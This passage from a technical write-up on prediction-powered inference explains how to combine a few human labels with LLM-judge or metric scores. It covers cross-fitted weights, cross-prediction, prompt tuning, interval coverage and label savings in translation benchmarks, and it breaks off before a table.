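Omitting the error in estimating the weight makes little difference at this scale when correlations are moderate. It matters most where the formula predicts the largest reduction in labels, because the weight must then be estimated from few labels. For a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives six labels, but the same-sample estimator needs 12 to reach the required variance and two-fold cross-fitting needs 16. Neither count includes an allowance for the error in the standard error itself.

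In the running example, a team might want to distinguish the true pass rate of 80% from a target of 70%. The plain average needs 126 labels, and the best-weight formula gives 95. Leave-one-out needs 98 and two-fold cross-fitting needs 102, so using the judge with either method saves about a fifth of the labels.

Chen and colleagues checked their formulas by simulation, mostly with the best weight supplied. For Gaussian data, estimating the weight instead changed the power, the probability of detecting the difference, by at most three percentage points. The formulas were least accurate below about 25 labels. With pass/fail data, 20 labels and a very accurate predictor, the predicted power was about 10% too high even with the best weight. With strongly skewed outcomes and few labels, predicted and simulated power differed by up to 14 percentage points. A team planning a study with so few labels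 should collect more than the formula gives.

The plan also needs a value for ρ². For pass/fail data, this can be calculated from the true pass rate, θ, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The earlier formula for the judge-only average gives the judge's pass rate, p_F, and the covariance is θ × (sensitivity − p_F).

The same judge helps less when one outcome is rare. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, ρ² is 0.64 if half the outputs pass, 0.25 if 5% do and 0.12 if 2% do. In one of Chen and colleagues' three applications, a planned study of skin images, only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. The best of three predictors ranked a random melanoma image above a random harmless one 83% of the time, but ρ² was still below 0.05, and the planned number of labels fell from 1,334 to 1,296. For average blood pressure, where ρ² was between 0.22 and 0.26, it fell from 187 to between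 142 and 149.

A small pool of unlabelled data can also limit the saving. In the third application, comparing the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, a predictor based on one gene reached a ρ² of 0.97. With only 500 unlabelled cells, the plan still required 325 labels instead of 785, a saving of 59% rather than 97%.

To compare two systems, people and the judge can score both systems' outputs on the same inputs. The label is then the difference between the two human scores, the judge score is the difference between the judge's two scores, and all the results for a single average apply to these differences. The relevant correlation is between the human and judge differences, and it can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either system alone.

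Gao and colleagues proposed choosing among automatic translation metrics by averaging the squared correlation over all pairs of systems, and called this average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that using the metric reduces the number of human labels needed by about 40%. On six translation datasets, they also estimated how the variance of the PPI estimate changes if the two systems receive different inputs instead of the same ones. On average, the variance more than doubled on three of the datasets and rose by between 11% and 33% on the other three.

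Gao and colleagues' ratio again assumes the best weight, and computing it from few labels makes a metric look better than it is. For Gaussian data, if a metric is uncorrelated with the human labels, its squared sample correlation still averages 1/(n − 1). With 20 labelled inputs, such a metric appears to save about 5% of the labels, when it actually saves none. Gao and colleagues tested their ratio on a hundred or more inputs, where the distortion is at most about one percentage point.

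## When the predictor itself is trained or tuned on the labels

So far, the judge's scores were fixed before anyone collected labels, and the evaluator used the labels to estimate at most one number, the weight. Many teams also use their labels to build the judge, by training a classifier, fine-tuning a language model, or rewriting the judge's instructions until its scores match the labels. If the same labels then enter the PPI correction, both the correction and the reported standard error are usually too small.

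### Why errors on the training outputs are too small

In the extreme case, a judge memorises the labels of the 20 labelled outputs and passes everything else. Its scores on the labelled outputs equal the human labels, so its average error there is zero and plain PPI makes no correction. The estimate is 100% with a reported standard error of zero, although the true pass rate is 80%. Choosing the labelled outputs at random doesn't help, because the judge behaves differently on them than on the rest.

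Ordinary training has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose the team predicts the human label by linear regression on ten features of each output, such as its length, and fits the regression to 50 labels. Least squares makes the errors on those 50 outputs average exactly zero, so the correction is again zero. If the features are Gaussian and unrelated to quality, the estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is 26% higher than that of the plain human average. The usual formula uses the errors on the training outputs, and gives a variance 20% lower than that of the plain human average.

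With a single feature, this regression is the same-sample estimator with an ordinary regression slope as its weight. Training a predictor therefore raises the same problem as estimating the weight, but with ten coefficients, or the millions in a neural network, instead of one.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and 3,192 locations with trusted labels. In each of 100 trials, they kept 319 to 957 of these labels, hid the rest, and used gradient-boosted trees to adapt an existing predictor of forest cover. When they trained one model on all the kept labels and then treated it as fixed, the 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The shortfall shrank as the number of labels grew.

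### Split-off training and cross-prediction

The simplest remedy is to train the model on some of the labels and run plain PPI on the others. The labels used for correction are then separate from those used for training, so everything that holds for a fixed judge still holds. As with the split-sample estimator, the drawback is that the training labels do not enter the average.

Zrnic and Candès propose cross-prediction to avoid this cost:

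1. Divide the n labelled outputs at random into K equal folds. They typically use ten.
2. For each fold k, train a model F⁽ᵏ⁾ on all the labels outside that fold.
3. Average each model's predictions over the unlabelled outputs.
4. Correct that average by the model's mean error on its own fold k, which it did not see in training.
5. Average the K results.

In one line, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/K) Σₖ [mean of F⁽ᵏ⁾ on unlabelled outputs + mean of (Y − F⁽ᵏ⁾) on fold k].

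Each bracket is a plain PPI estimate from a model that the labels in fold k did not influence. That model was fitted on neither the outputs in fold k nor the unlabelled outputs, so the argument for a fixed judge applies. Each bracket is therefore unbiased, however poor the model, and so is the average of the brackets.

For linear regression on Gaussian features, the errors of all these methods have exact formulas. The table gives the relative error R with 50 labels, very large N, and features that predict nothing:

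| Number of features | All labels used twice: reported | All labels used twice: actual | Half split off for training | Cross-prediction, two folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 2.09 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.71 | 15.3 | 7.67 |

If the features do carry information, every entry shrinks by the share of the variance they explain. With ten features that explain half of the variance, R is 0.88 for cross-prediction and 1.77 for split-off training.

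Two folds are a poor choice here because each regression has only 25 labels. With ten folds, each would have 45, and R for ten useless features would fall from 1.77 to about 1.30, still slightly above the 1.26 of the regression that uses every label twice. For this kind of predictor, cross-prediction gives reliable standard errors with a small loss of accuracy.

### Confidence intervals and stability

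The estimate is unbiased for any training method and any number of labels, but confidence intervals require further assumptions. The K models share most of their training labels, so the terms in the estimate depend on one another, and the usual central limit theorem does not apply directly.

Zrnic and Candès solve this with a stability condition. Let F̄ be the average model, the one that would result from training on many independent sets of labels and averaging the predictions. The condition is that, as n grows,

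√(K × Var(F⁽¹⁾ − F̄)) → 0,

where the variance is over new outputs, for a given trained model. Each model must settle down to the average one, but the average one can be inaccurate. With a fixed number of folds, the models may converge at any speed. Leave-one-out training is more demanding, because K then grows with n and the variance has to shrink faster to compensate.

Under this condition the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with variance

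Var(F̄)/N + Var(Y − F̄)/n.

This is the variance of plain PPI with F̄ as a fixed judge. Nobody observes F̄, so Zrnic and Candès approximate it by retraining. They draw random subsets of the labels, train a model on each, and measure its errors on the labels left out. Their simulations used 30 such models in addition to the ten used for the estimate. Training these extra models takes little compute for small tree models but a lot for a language model.

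They concede that the condition is hard to verify for complex models, and rely on experiments to show that the intervals work.

### What the simulations found

In their main simulation, Zrnic and Candès drew labels with a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, and varied whether two features explained none, half or all of that variance. They used 10,000 unlabelled outputs and between 100 and 1,000 labels. Cross-prediction trained gradient-boosted trees in ten folds, while split-off PPI trained them on half of the labels. Across 100 trials per setting, coverage was close to the 90% target for all three methods.

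To compare stability, they measured how far the ends of the intervals moved from trial to trial. The table gives the standard deviation of the endpoints with 100 labels, averaged over the lower and upper ends:

| Share of variance explained by the features | Classical | Cross-prediction | Split-off PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

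Cross-prediction was better than split-off training in every setting. It improved on the average of the human labels only when the features were informative enough, and when they explained half the variance it only matched that average.

In the first row, where the predictor was trained on noise, squaring the ratio of 0.27 to 0.21 suggests that cross-prediction had about 1.6 times the variance of the human average. The trees fitted spurious patterns in the training labels, and because cross-prediction gives the predictions a weight of 1, all of the resulting noise entered the estimate. By comparison, a fixed but useless judge with a cross-fitted weight would raise the mean-squared error by only 2% with 100 labels.

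On the deforestation data, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than both split-off PPI and the labels alone. It did the same in a study of how income relates to age and sex, which used Californian survey data with tens of thousands of labels. In that study, split-off PPI gave wider intervals than the labels alone, although it set aside only a fifth of the labels for training.

### Adding a weight to a trained predictor

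Cross-prediction uses cross-fitting to learn the judge scores and then gives them full weight, whereas cross-fitting the weight takes the scores as given and estimates how much weight they should get. A team that trains its own judge on few labels has reason to do both, since a weight near zero would have prevented most of the damage in the first row of the table.

In the supplement to their work on power analysis, Chen and colleagues combine the two by giving the fold-trained predictors one common weight:

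θ̂ = mean of Y + λ × (mean of all F⁽ᵏ⁾ on unlabelled outputs − mean of out-of-fold F on labelled outputs).

The out-of-fold prediction for an output comes from the model that did not train on that output. If the models are stable, the large-sample variance and the best weight follow the earlier formulas, with the average model F̄ in place of the judge. Setting the weight to 1 gives cross-prediction.

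The derivation treats the weight λ as known. Estimating λ from the same labels brings back the problems of the same-sample estimator, though only for one coefficient. Ordinary cross-fitting of λ doesn't remove them completely. If the evaluator estimates the weight for fold 1 on the labels in the other folds, the predictions for those labels come from models trained on fold 1, so the weight still depends on fold 1. To remove this dependence, the evaluator has to set fold 1 aside and repeat both training and weighting within the remaining labels. With 20 labels split into two halves, each half would then supply ten labels for both tasks.

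Chen and colleagues did not test this nested version. They cross-fitted the weight in one logistic regression simulation, where the predictor was a simulated classifier that needed no training. In that simulation, predicted and simulated power differed by up to ten percentage points, mostly when labels were few and the classifier was accurate.

With many labels and a simple predictor, the weight on the predictions makes little difference. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compares seven estimators for online experiments in which early signals, such as a website visit, predict a later outcome, such as a purchase. Chen used five-fold regressions to get an out-of-fold prediction for every customer, then weighted these predictions with PPI++. Chen reports that cross-prediction gave nearly the same results as PPI++.

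This agreement is expected in that setting because the best weight is close to a regression slope, which is about 1 when the predictions already come from a well-estimated regression. The featured simulations had 10,000 units, 2,000 of them with known outcomes, and the regression had only four coefficients. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about what happens with a flexible model and 50 labels. Overfitted predictions vary too much, which pushes the best weight below 1.

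### When cross-fitting reaches the best possible variance

The earlier optimality results covered methods that use only labels and scores. A trained predictor can also use the content of the outputs, so PPI can achieve a lower variance than those results allow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) derives the new lower bound. Let m be the expected human label given all the predictor's inputs. For very large N, no well-behaved estimator can have a large-sample variance below Var(Y − m)/n, which is the variance of plain PPI with m as the judge.

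Lee and Kim prove that cross-fitted PPI reaches this limit if the average squared distance between the out-of-fold predictions and m shrinks to zero, at any rate. Similar theorems in causal inference often require estimation errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Zrnic and Candès require only that the models stabilize, possibly around a poor predictor. Lee and Kim's condition is stronger because the predictions must converge to m, but it guarantees the optimal variance.

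Lee and Kim also study training one model on all the labels, without folds, and correcting the standard error. This works for methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, because the final estimate is then also a weighted sum of labels, with known weights. The correction also requires an estimate of the noise in the labels, which they compute from the training errors, dividing by n minus the model's effective number of parameters, much as ordinary regression does. They prove that the corrected intervals are valid for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves. The correction has to be derived separately for each type of predictor, and the theorem does not cover a fine-tuned language model.

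Their simulations compare the versions over 10,000 repetitions. The label is a wavy function of one feature plus noise with variance 1. The first function is a strong periodic wave that accounts for about 94% of the variation in the labels. The second is a gentle slope with narrow bumps and dips, and accounts for about 60%. The cross-fitted version uses five folds. Each cell gives the root-mean-squared error and the coverage of 95% intervals, for a pool of 500 units:

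| Function | Labels | Classical | One fit, no correction | Cross-fitted | One fit, corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 50 | 0.58, 95% | 0.55, 58% | 0.56, 92% | 0.55, 91% |
| Periodic | 100 | 0.41, 95% | 0.28, 84% | 0.30, 94% | 0.28, 94% |
| Slope with bumps | 50 | 0.23, 94% | 0.52, 42% | 0.51, 91% | 0.52, 92% |
| Slope with bumps | 100 | 0.16, 95% | 0.22, 70% | 0.23, 93% | 0.22, 94% |
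| Slope with bumps | 200 | 0.114, 95% | 0.109, 90% | 0.119, 96% | 0.109, 95% |

The single-fit versions have the same error because they give the same estimate and differ only in their intervals. Without a correction, coverage falls as low as 42%. Cross-fitting and the variance correction both restore most of the lost coverage, but neither quite reaches 95% with 50 labels.

Lee and Kim's own results contradict their conclusion that the cross-fitted and variance-corrected versions beat the classical estimator in every scenario. For the second function with 50 labels, both have more than twice the classical error, so their mean-squared error is about five times as large. Cross-fitting needs about 250 labels from this pool to match the classical estimator. Using the true function as the predictor would have given an error of 0.15 with 50 labels, well below the classical 0.23, so the features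 were informative enough, but 50 points were too few to locate the function's narrow bumps.

The mean-squared error can thus be far above its limit of Var(Y − m)/n at the sample sizes typical of human evaluation. Except for the second function with 50 labels, cross-fitting is slightly less accurate than a single fit in these comparisons, because each of its models trains on only 80% of the labels.

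### Tuning a judge's prompt on the labelled outputs

Many teams adjust the prompt of a language-model judge, though few train one from scratch. They run the judge on the labelled outputs, read the cases where it disagrees with the annotators, and rewrite the instructions until most disagreements are gone. This is training on the labels, even though no model parameter changes. Copying labelled outputs into the prompt as worked examples comes close to memorisation, because the prompt then contains the labels for those outputs. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge with people from the data used to validate it.

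None of the studies above measured how much prompt tuning distorts a PPI estimate, but a calculation shows how large the effect can be. It uses the weaker system from earlier, with a true pass rate of 50%, and a judge that passes 40% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones. The judge-only average is 65%, so the correction should be 15 percentage points. The team has 20 labelled outputs, ten good and ten bad. It tries ten prompts, all with these error rates, and keeps the one that agrees with the most labels.

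If the prompts make their errors independently, the winning prompt agrees with 88% of the labels on average, although its true agreement rate is 75%. Its average error on the labelled outputs is about 8 points instead of 15. Plain PPI then gives an average estimate of about 57%, which is 7 points too high, because the selection leaves almost half of the judge's bias uncorrected.

The bias from choosing among equally good prompts shrinks only as 1/√n, more slowly than the bias from estimating a weight. Because the standard error also shrinks as 1/√n, the bias stays at roughly 0.6 standard errors. With 100 labels, half of them "good", the estimate is still about 3 points too high. In practice, prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same outputs, which reduces the bias, but many rounds of revision increase it.

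The safe course is to tune the prompt on labels that will not enter the estimate, and to freeze both the prompt and the model version before scoring the rest. With few labels, this substantially reduces precision. Setting aside a quarter of them raises the variance by a third. In the running example, tuning on five of the 20 labels improves the estimate only if it raises the correlation from 0.5 to more than 0.66, even if the evaluator knows the best weight. Tuning on ten must raise it above 0.79. Five outputs also provide little information for tuning, since a judge that errs on 16% of outputs makes fewer than one error on them on average.

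Cross-prediction can avoid setting labels aside for tuning if a program does the tuning. The program searches for the best prompt K times, leaving out a different fold each time, and the judge uses each resulting prompt to score the left-out fold and all the unlabelled outputs. The estimate is unbiased, but each unlabelled output may need up to K scores. The confidence intervals may also be unreliable. When several prompts are about equally good, the searches may select different ones however many labels there are, so the judges may not converge as the stability condition requires. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (Fava, 2026) shows that the dependence between folds is usually negligible in large samples, but that in comparable cases, such as testing which of two fitted models predicts better, ordinary cross-fitted intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

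A team that edits the prompt by hand cannot cross-fit, because people cannot forget the outputs they have already read. The team can instead tune on labels from an earlier version of the system or from a similar task, which is better than using its new labels. It can also fix faults that are visible without labels, such as scores in the wrong format. The estimate stays unbiased if the team looks for these faults across all the outputs, regardless of which are labelled. Because the outputs to label are chosen at random, the changes then favour neither the labelled nor the unlabelled outputs.

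## Measured error and interval coverage with few labels

The same-sample estimator has an exact error formula only for Gaussian data, and an error formula doesn't determine how often a confidence interval will contain the true value. Experiments can measure both the error and how often the interval is right. An experimenter takes a dataset in which every item already has a trusted label, hides most of the labels, and compares each method's result with the average over the full set.

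### Proteins and galaxies

Mani and colleagues ran this test on two scientific datasets that Angelopoulos and colleagues had used for PPI++. In the first, the label records whether part of a protein lacks a fixed structure, and the prediction comes from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. In the second, the label records whether a galaxy has spiral arms, and the prediction comes from an image classifier.

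For each sample size below 50, they drew a random set of labelled items 50,000 times and treated the remaining items as unlabelled. To imitate weaker judges, they replaced the original predictions with artificial pass/fail scores generated from the true labels, with one chosen probability of passing a good item and another of passing a bad one.

AlphaFold's original predictions have a correlation of 0.81 with the labels. With these predictions, the same-sample estimator had a lower mean-squared error than the classical one from 10 labels upwards, and the cross-fitted estimator from 20. For the original galaxy predictions, the thresholds were 6 and 12. (These are total label counts, following the paper's definition of n, although its appendix mentions drawing 2n labels for sample splitting.)

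The degraded predictions followed the pattern expected from the theory. Some did worse than the human average at small sample sizes and better beyond a certain size, while others only narrowed the gap within the range tested. PPI++ eventually had the lower error for every judge with a non-zero correlation. The same-sample estimator tended to be more accurate than the cross-fitted one.

For Gaussian data with a correlation of 0.81, the same-sample estimator would break even at 4 labels and the cross-fitted one at 8. The measured thresholds for AlphaFold are two and a half times as high, so the Gaussian condition, which Mani and colleagues offer as a rule of thumb, underestimates the number of labels needed here.

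The likely reason is that the labels are pass/fail and one outcome is rarer than the other. Suppose the judge's scores are also pass/fail, have the same pass rate as the labels, and correlate with them at 0.81. By the exact formula, cross-fitting then breaks even at 6 labels if half the items pass, 14 if 80% do, 20 if 85% do, and 34 if 90% do. So a moderate imbalance is enough to explain the AlphaFold threshold. The factor of two between the estimators does carry over from Gaussian data to both datasets, because cross-fitting estimates each weight on half the labels.

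### How each interval is built

A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The methods differ only in the standard error, which earlier sections derived. The same-sample version treats λ̂ as if it were known in advance. The cross-fitted version combines the variances from the two halves, each computed using the weight estimated on the other half.

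The earlier sample of 20 labels shows the difference. The humans and the judge both passed 17 outputs and both failed two, and the judge wrongly passed one. The cross-fitted result depends on how these three unusual outputs fall into the two halves:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.85 | 0.082 | 0.69 to 1.01 |
| Same-sample | 0.79 | 0.057 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
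| Cross-fitted, one joint fail in each half | 0.79 | 0.056 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Cross-fitted, both joint fails and the wrong pass together | 0.75 | 0.076 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Cross-fitted, both joint fails in one half, wrong pass in the other | 0.74 | 0.083 | 0.58 to 0.90 |

In just over half of the splits, the cross-fitted interval is as short as the same-sample one. In the rest, the two weights differ greatly, and the cross-fitted standard error is nearly as large as the classical one or slightly larger.

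### Why a more accurate estimate can have a worse interval

An interval contains the truth when the estimate's error is less than 1.96 times the reported standard error. A method can therefore reduce its typical error and still lose coverage if its reported standard error shrinks proportionally more.

With AlphaFold's original predictions and 20 labels, the same-sample intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than the classical and cross-fitted intervals did. Mani and colleagues found the same ordering with AlphaFold predictions degraded to a correlation of 0.48, and similar results on the galaxy data. As the correlation fell, both kinds of PPI++ interval became wider, but only the cross-fitted ones widened enough to match classical coverage.

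The Gaussian formulas show how large the mismatch can be. The next table gives typical interval widths for 20 labels, as a fraction of the classical width. The same-sample column uses the plug-in variance estimate, which is never above the classical estimate, as an earlier section showed. The middle column gives the width based on the same-sample estimator's true error.

| Correlation | Same-sample, as reported | Same-sample, as justified | Cross-fitted |
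|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

At a correlation of 0.81, switching to cross-fitting makes the interval 43% wider. Lower accuracy accounts for 11% of extra width, and the rest makes up for the understated standard error. At a correlation of 0.48, the cross-fitted interval is only 5% narrower than the classical one, so a judge of this quality gives a team with 20 labels little extra precision that it can safely report.

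At 0.81, the same-sample standard error is typically 23% too small. If it were 23% too small in every sample, a 95% interval would contain the truth 87% of the time. The AlphaFold figure is also 87%, assuming the usual 95% target, but the match is partly luck because the AlphaFold labels are not Gaussian and a real standard error varies from sample to sample.

The choice of variance formula also matters more for a good judge. For Gaussian data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, the true variance is 0.43 times the classical variance. The plug-in formula gives a ratio of 0.26 on average, while the sample variance of Y − λ̂F gives 0.41. The second formula, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also use, is therefore the better choice for the same-sample estimator with a good judge.

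### Separating the weight from ordinary small-sample error

Normal intervals also contain the truth too rarely when no judge is involved, so the classical interval is the right control. With 20 Gaussian labels, the classical 95% interval contains the truth about 93.5% of the time, because the standard deviation is estimated from only 20 labels. Replacing 1.96 with 2.09, the value from Student's t distribution, corrects this.

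For pass/fail labels, the shortfall can be much larger. In the running example, the classical interval covers the true pass rate 92% of the time when that rate is 80%. When the rate is 95%, coverage drops to 64%, because all 20 outputs pass in 36% of samples and the interval then has zero width at 100%. The classical interval doesn't use a weight, so cross-fitting can't fix its low coverage.

The Wilson score interval is better for a single pass rate, and Arawjo recommends it for small evaluations after comparing many methods by simulation. For 17 passes out of 20, it runs from 0.64 to 0.95, whereas the classical interval extended above 1. Arawjo advises against most bootstrap intervals, which resample the data to estimate uncertainty, because they were almost always too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

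In the AlphaFold experiments, the cross-fitted intervals had the same coverage as the classical intervals, so any shortfall from the nominal level came from ordinary small-sample error. The same-sample intervals fell further short because they reused the labels.

Gao and colleagues separated the two causes more directly, by simulating comparisons between two equally good systems. Each comparison had 20 inputs with human labels and 800 with automatic scores only. They tested at the 5% level whether the first system was better, so a correct test would give a false positive 5% of the time. One version of the test estimated the weight and all variances from the data, as a same-sample evaluator would. Another received the true variances and covariance. The results over 10,000 repetitions were:

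| Data | Correlation | Everything estimated | True values supplied | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Normal | 0.7 | 10.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.3 | 8.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.7 | 12.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

The corresponding test on human labels alone never had a false-positive rate above 5.9%. For normal data and a correlation of 0.7, ordinary small-sample error therefore accounts for at most one percentage point of the excess, and estimating the covariance and the weight accounts for the other four or five. A nominal 90% interval would contain the truth about 79% of the time with PPI++, compared with at least 88% with human labels alone. The better metric also has the higher false-positive rate, just as the understatement in the Gaussian table is larger at 0.81 than at 0.48.

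The permutation test in the last column does not use a standard error. For each input, it computes the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. It then flips the signs of both differences at random, re-estimates the weight, and recalculates the estimate. After 1,000 rounds, the p-value is roughly the share of rounds with an estimate at least as large as the original one. Re-estimating the weight in every round lets the test account for the noise in the weight.

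The test assumes that the two differences are jointly symmetric around their means, and the evaluator must first subtract the average automatic difference. The test detects real differences less often than the standard test, especially with few labels. Part of the standard test's apparent advantage, however, comes from rejecting the null hypothesis too easily.

### False positives from language-model judges

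Using raw judge scores without a correction is much riskier than using an imperfect correction. As the introduction described, Arawjo found that significance tests on raw scores can produce many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. For pass/fail scores, the false-positive rate was about 37% with a judge whose Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect". On continuous scores, the risk of false positives rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human.

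A likely explanation is that random errors hide systematic ones. Suppose a judge favours long answers, and one system writes longer answers than the other. If the judge's scores are also noisy, the noise may hide this bias. A more consistent judge agrees better with people, but its bias toward length is then clear enough to be mistaken for a real difference between the systems.

Systematic errors can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which new instructions make a system's feedback better by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. On 60 items per version, the new version's average judge score was 0.08 points lower. After a correction based on 15 human-labelled items per version, the new version was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Judge and human scores agreed well, so checking their agreement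 would not have revealed the problem.

Arawjo then tested corrected versions of nine common significance tests, each in about 2,000 simulated situations with no true difference. The situations combined several kinds of judge bias and noise with different numbers of labels. Under random labelling, the corrected tests had false-positive rates near 5%, while the uncorrected tests often had much higher rates.

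These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found up to 12.3% with 20 labels. But Arawjo simulated the version of PPI++ in the evalstats software, which shrinks the weight and accounts for its sampling error, rather than the ordinary same-sample estimator. An evaluator who codes the standard PPI++ formula should not expect the same good calibration as this modified version.

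A small labelled sample can also agree with the judge completely. A judge that errs on 4% of outputs will match all of 20 human labels 44% of the time. The PPI interval is then computed as if the judge were perfect, which makes it far too narrow. Until the software guards against this, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items to each labelled set, one for each direction of judge error. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval to allow for some disagreement.

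### How many labels a judge saves

Arawjo also measured how many human labels a judge saves. In simulations with a pool of 1,000 judge-scored outputs, Arawjo compared the power of the corrected tests with that of tests on human labels alone. If 30 labels plus the judge detect differences as often as 45 labels without it, the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by 1.5. This multiplier is based on statistical power, while the relative error R is based on mean-squared error. For an average, 1/R should give a similar multiplier.

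The table compares the simulated multipliers with 1/R for Gaussian data, 30 labels and very large N:

| Squared correlation | Best weight known | Same-sample | Two-fold cross-fitted | Arawjo's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.13 | as low as 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.57 on average, at least 1.36 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 1.94 | about 2.3 |

The simulated multipliers cover many label budgets and types of test, so only their general size is comparable. Like the formulas, they show modest gains at 0.4 and very small ones at 0.2.

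Arawjo concludes that a judge should have a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63), and that one below 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45) is not worth using. The judge in the running example has a squared correlation of 0.25, just above the lower cut-off. These cut-offs are practical recommendations that allow for the work of setting up and checking a judge. A weaker judge can still reduce the error slightly if its scores already exist.

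Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each system or condition. The software's minimum of 15 is partly a matter of judgement. In the simulations, false positives were hardest to control without losing power at 15 labels, and Eyre and Madras had also found that PPI can do poorly with very few labels.

The Gaussian formulas support a floor of about this size. With 15 labels and a squared correlation of 0.2, the same-sample estimator has a multiplier of 1.13, equivalent to two extra labels. Two-fold cross-fitting needs more than 14 labels to benefit from a judge with this correlation. With 30 labels and a squared correlation of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of 13 labels under cross-fitting and 16 under the same-sample estimator.

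### What existing metrics achieve

Few automatic metrics reach these correlations when the task is to compare systems. Gao and colleagues calculated the saving ratio described earlier, the average squared correlation between human and automatic score differences, for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six datasets from the WMT machine-translation competitions of 2022 to 2024. The table shows the metric with the highest ratio for five of these datasets. MetricX, COMET-22 and the CometKiwi models are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. The last column applies the Gaussian rule for two-fold cross-fitting to a pair of systems whose squared correlation equals that ratio.

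| Translation task | Best metric | Labels saved | Labels needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 18 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 20 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 26 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 16 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 24 |

None of them reaches Arawjo's lower cut-off of 0.2, even with the best metric chosen after the fact. BLEU, an older score based on word overlap, saved between 0.3% and 1.4% on four of the five tasks. At 1.4%, by the same rule, cross-fitting needs almost 150 labels before it gains anything.

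A metric can rank systems very well and still save few labels. GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors, is the closest of these metrics to a language-model judge. On the Japanese–English task, its average scores for the systems had a correlation of 0.985 with the human averages, the fourth highest of 35 metrics, but using it saved only 6.2% of the labels. Averaging over more than a thousand inputs removes most of a metric's random errors, but the saving from PPI depends on how well the metric predicts human judgments of individual outputs.

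Metrics also correlate less with human scores when the quantity of interest is the difference between two systems on the same inputs. Averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for a single system and 0.17 to 0.25 for the difference, depending on the dataset. Some of the correlation for a single system probably comes from inputs that are hard for every system, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes this part. Using the same inputs was still the better design, because the subtraction also removes much of the variation in the human scores.

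To check that the ratio predicts real savings, Gao and colleagues resampled the data and counted how many labels each metric saved in reaching 80% power. Across metrics, these counts correlated with the ratio at between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the dataset.

They also measured coverage on these data, with 20 to 200 human labels and 800 unlabelled inputs. Intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Coverage of the PPI++ intervals stayed close to 95%, and they were narrower than intervals from human labels alone. This coverage is better than the simulations with a correlation of 0.7 might suggest, but the real correlations were much lower. With a weak metric, the estimated weight is usually small, so its errors distort the reported standard error less, but the metric also narrows the interval less.

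The datasets date from 2022 to 2024, and newer judges may track human scores more closely than the metrics tested on these datasets. But the systems under evaluation have also improved, and by Dorner and colleagues' argument, this limits the benefit of a better judge.

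## Making the weight less noisy

With 20 labels in the running example, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.31 around a best value of 0.5, and this noise removes much of the gain from using the judge. An evaluator can reduce the noise by pulling the weight toward a chosen value, limiting its range, or using labels from other evaluations. Most of these methods bias the weight, but the final estimate stays unbiased if the weight and the average are computed from separate labels.

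### Ridge regression

Eyre and Madras treat the weight as a regression slope, so they turn to a standard remedy for noisy slopes. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large slopes, which here puts a positive number α in the denominator:

λ̂ = Cov(Y, F) / (Var(F) + α),

with sample values for the covariance and variance. They then divide by 1 + n/N, as PPI++ does. Setting α to zero gives PPI++, and a very large α gives the classical estimator. To choose α, they use cross-validation on the labelled outputs. This fits the slope on some of the labels with several values of α and keeps the value that best predicts the labels left out. Prediction error is a suitable criterion because the variance of Y − λF also determines the variance of PPI.

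If the evaluator fixes α in advance and knows Var(F), ridge simply multiplies the PPI++ weight by a constant, c = Var(F)/(Var(F) + α). The earlier error formulas then need only a small change. The constant multiplies the gain from the judge by 2c − c² and the cost of the noise by c². Halving the weight therefore keeps three quarters of the gain and removes three quarters of the cost. For the same-sample estimator with Gaussian data and very large N,

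R = 1 − (2c − c²)ρ² + c²(1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

With 20 labels, this gives:

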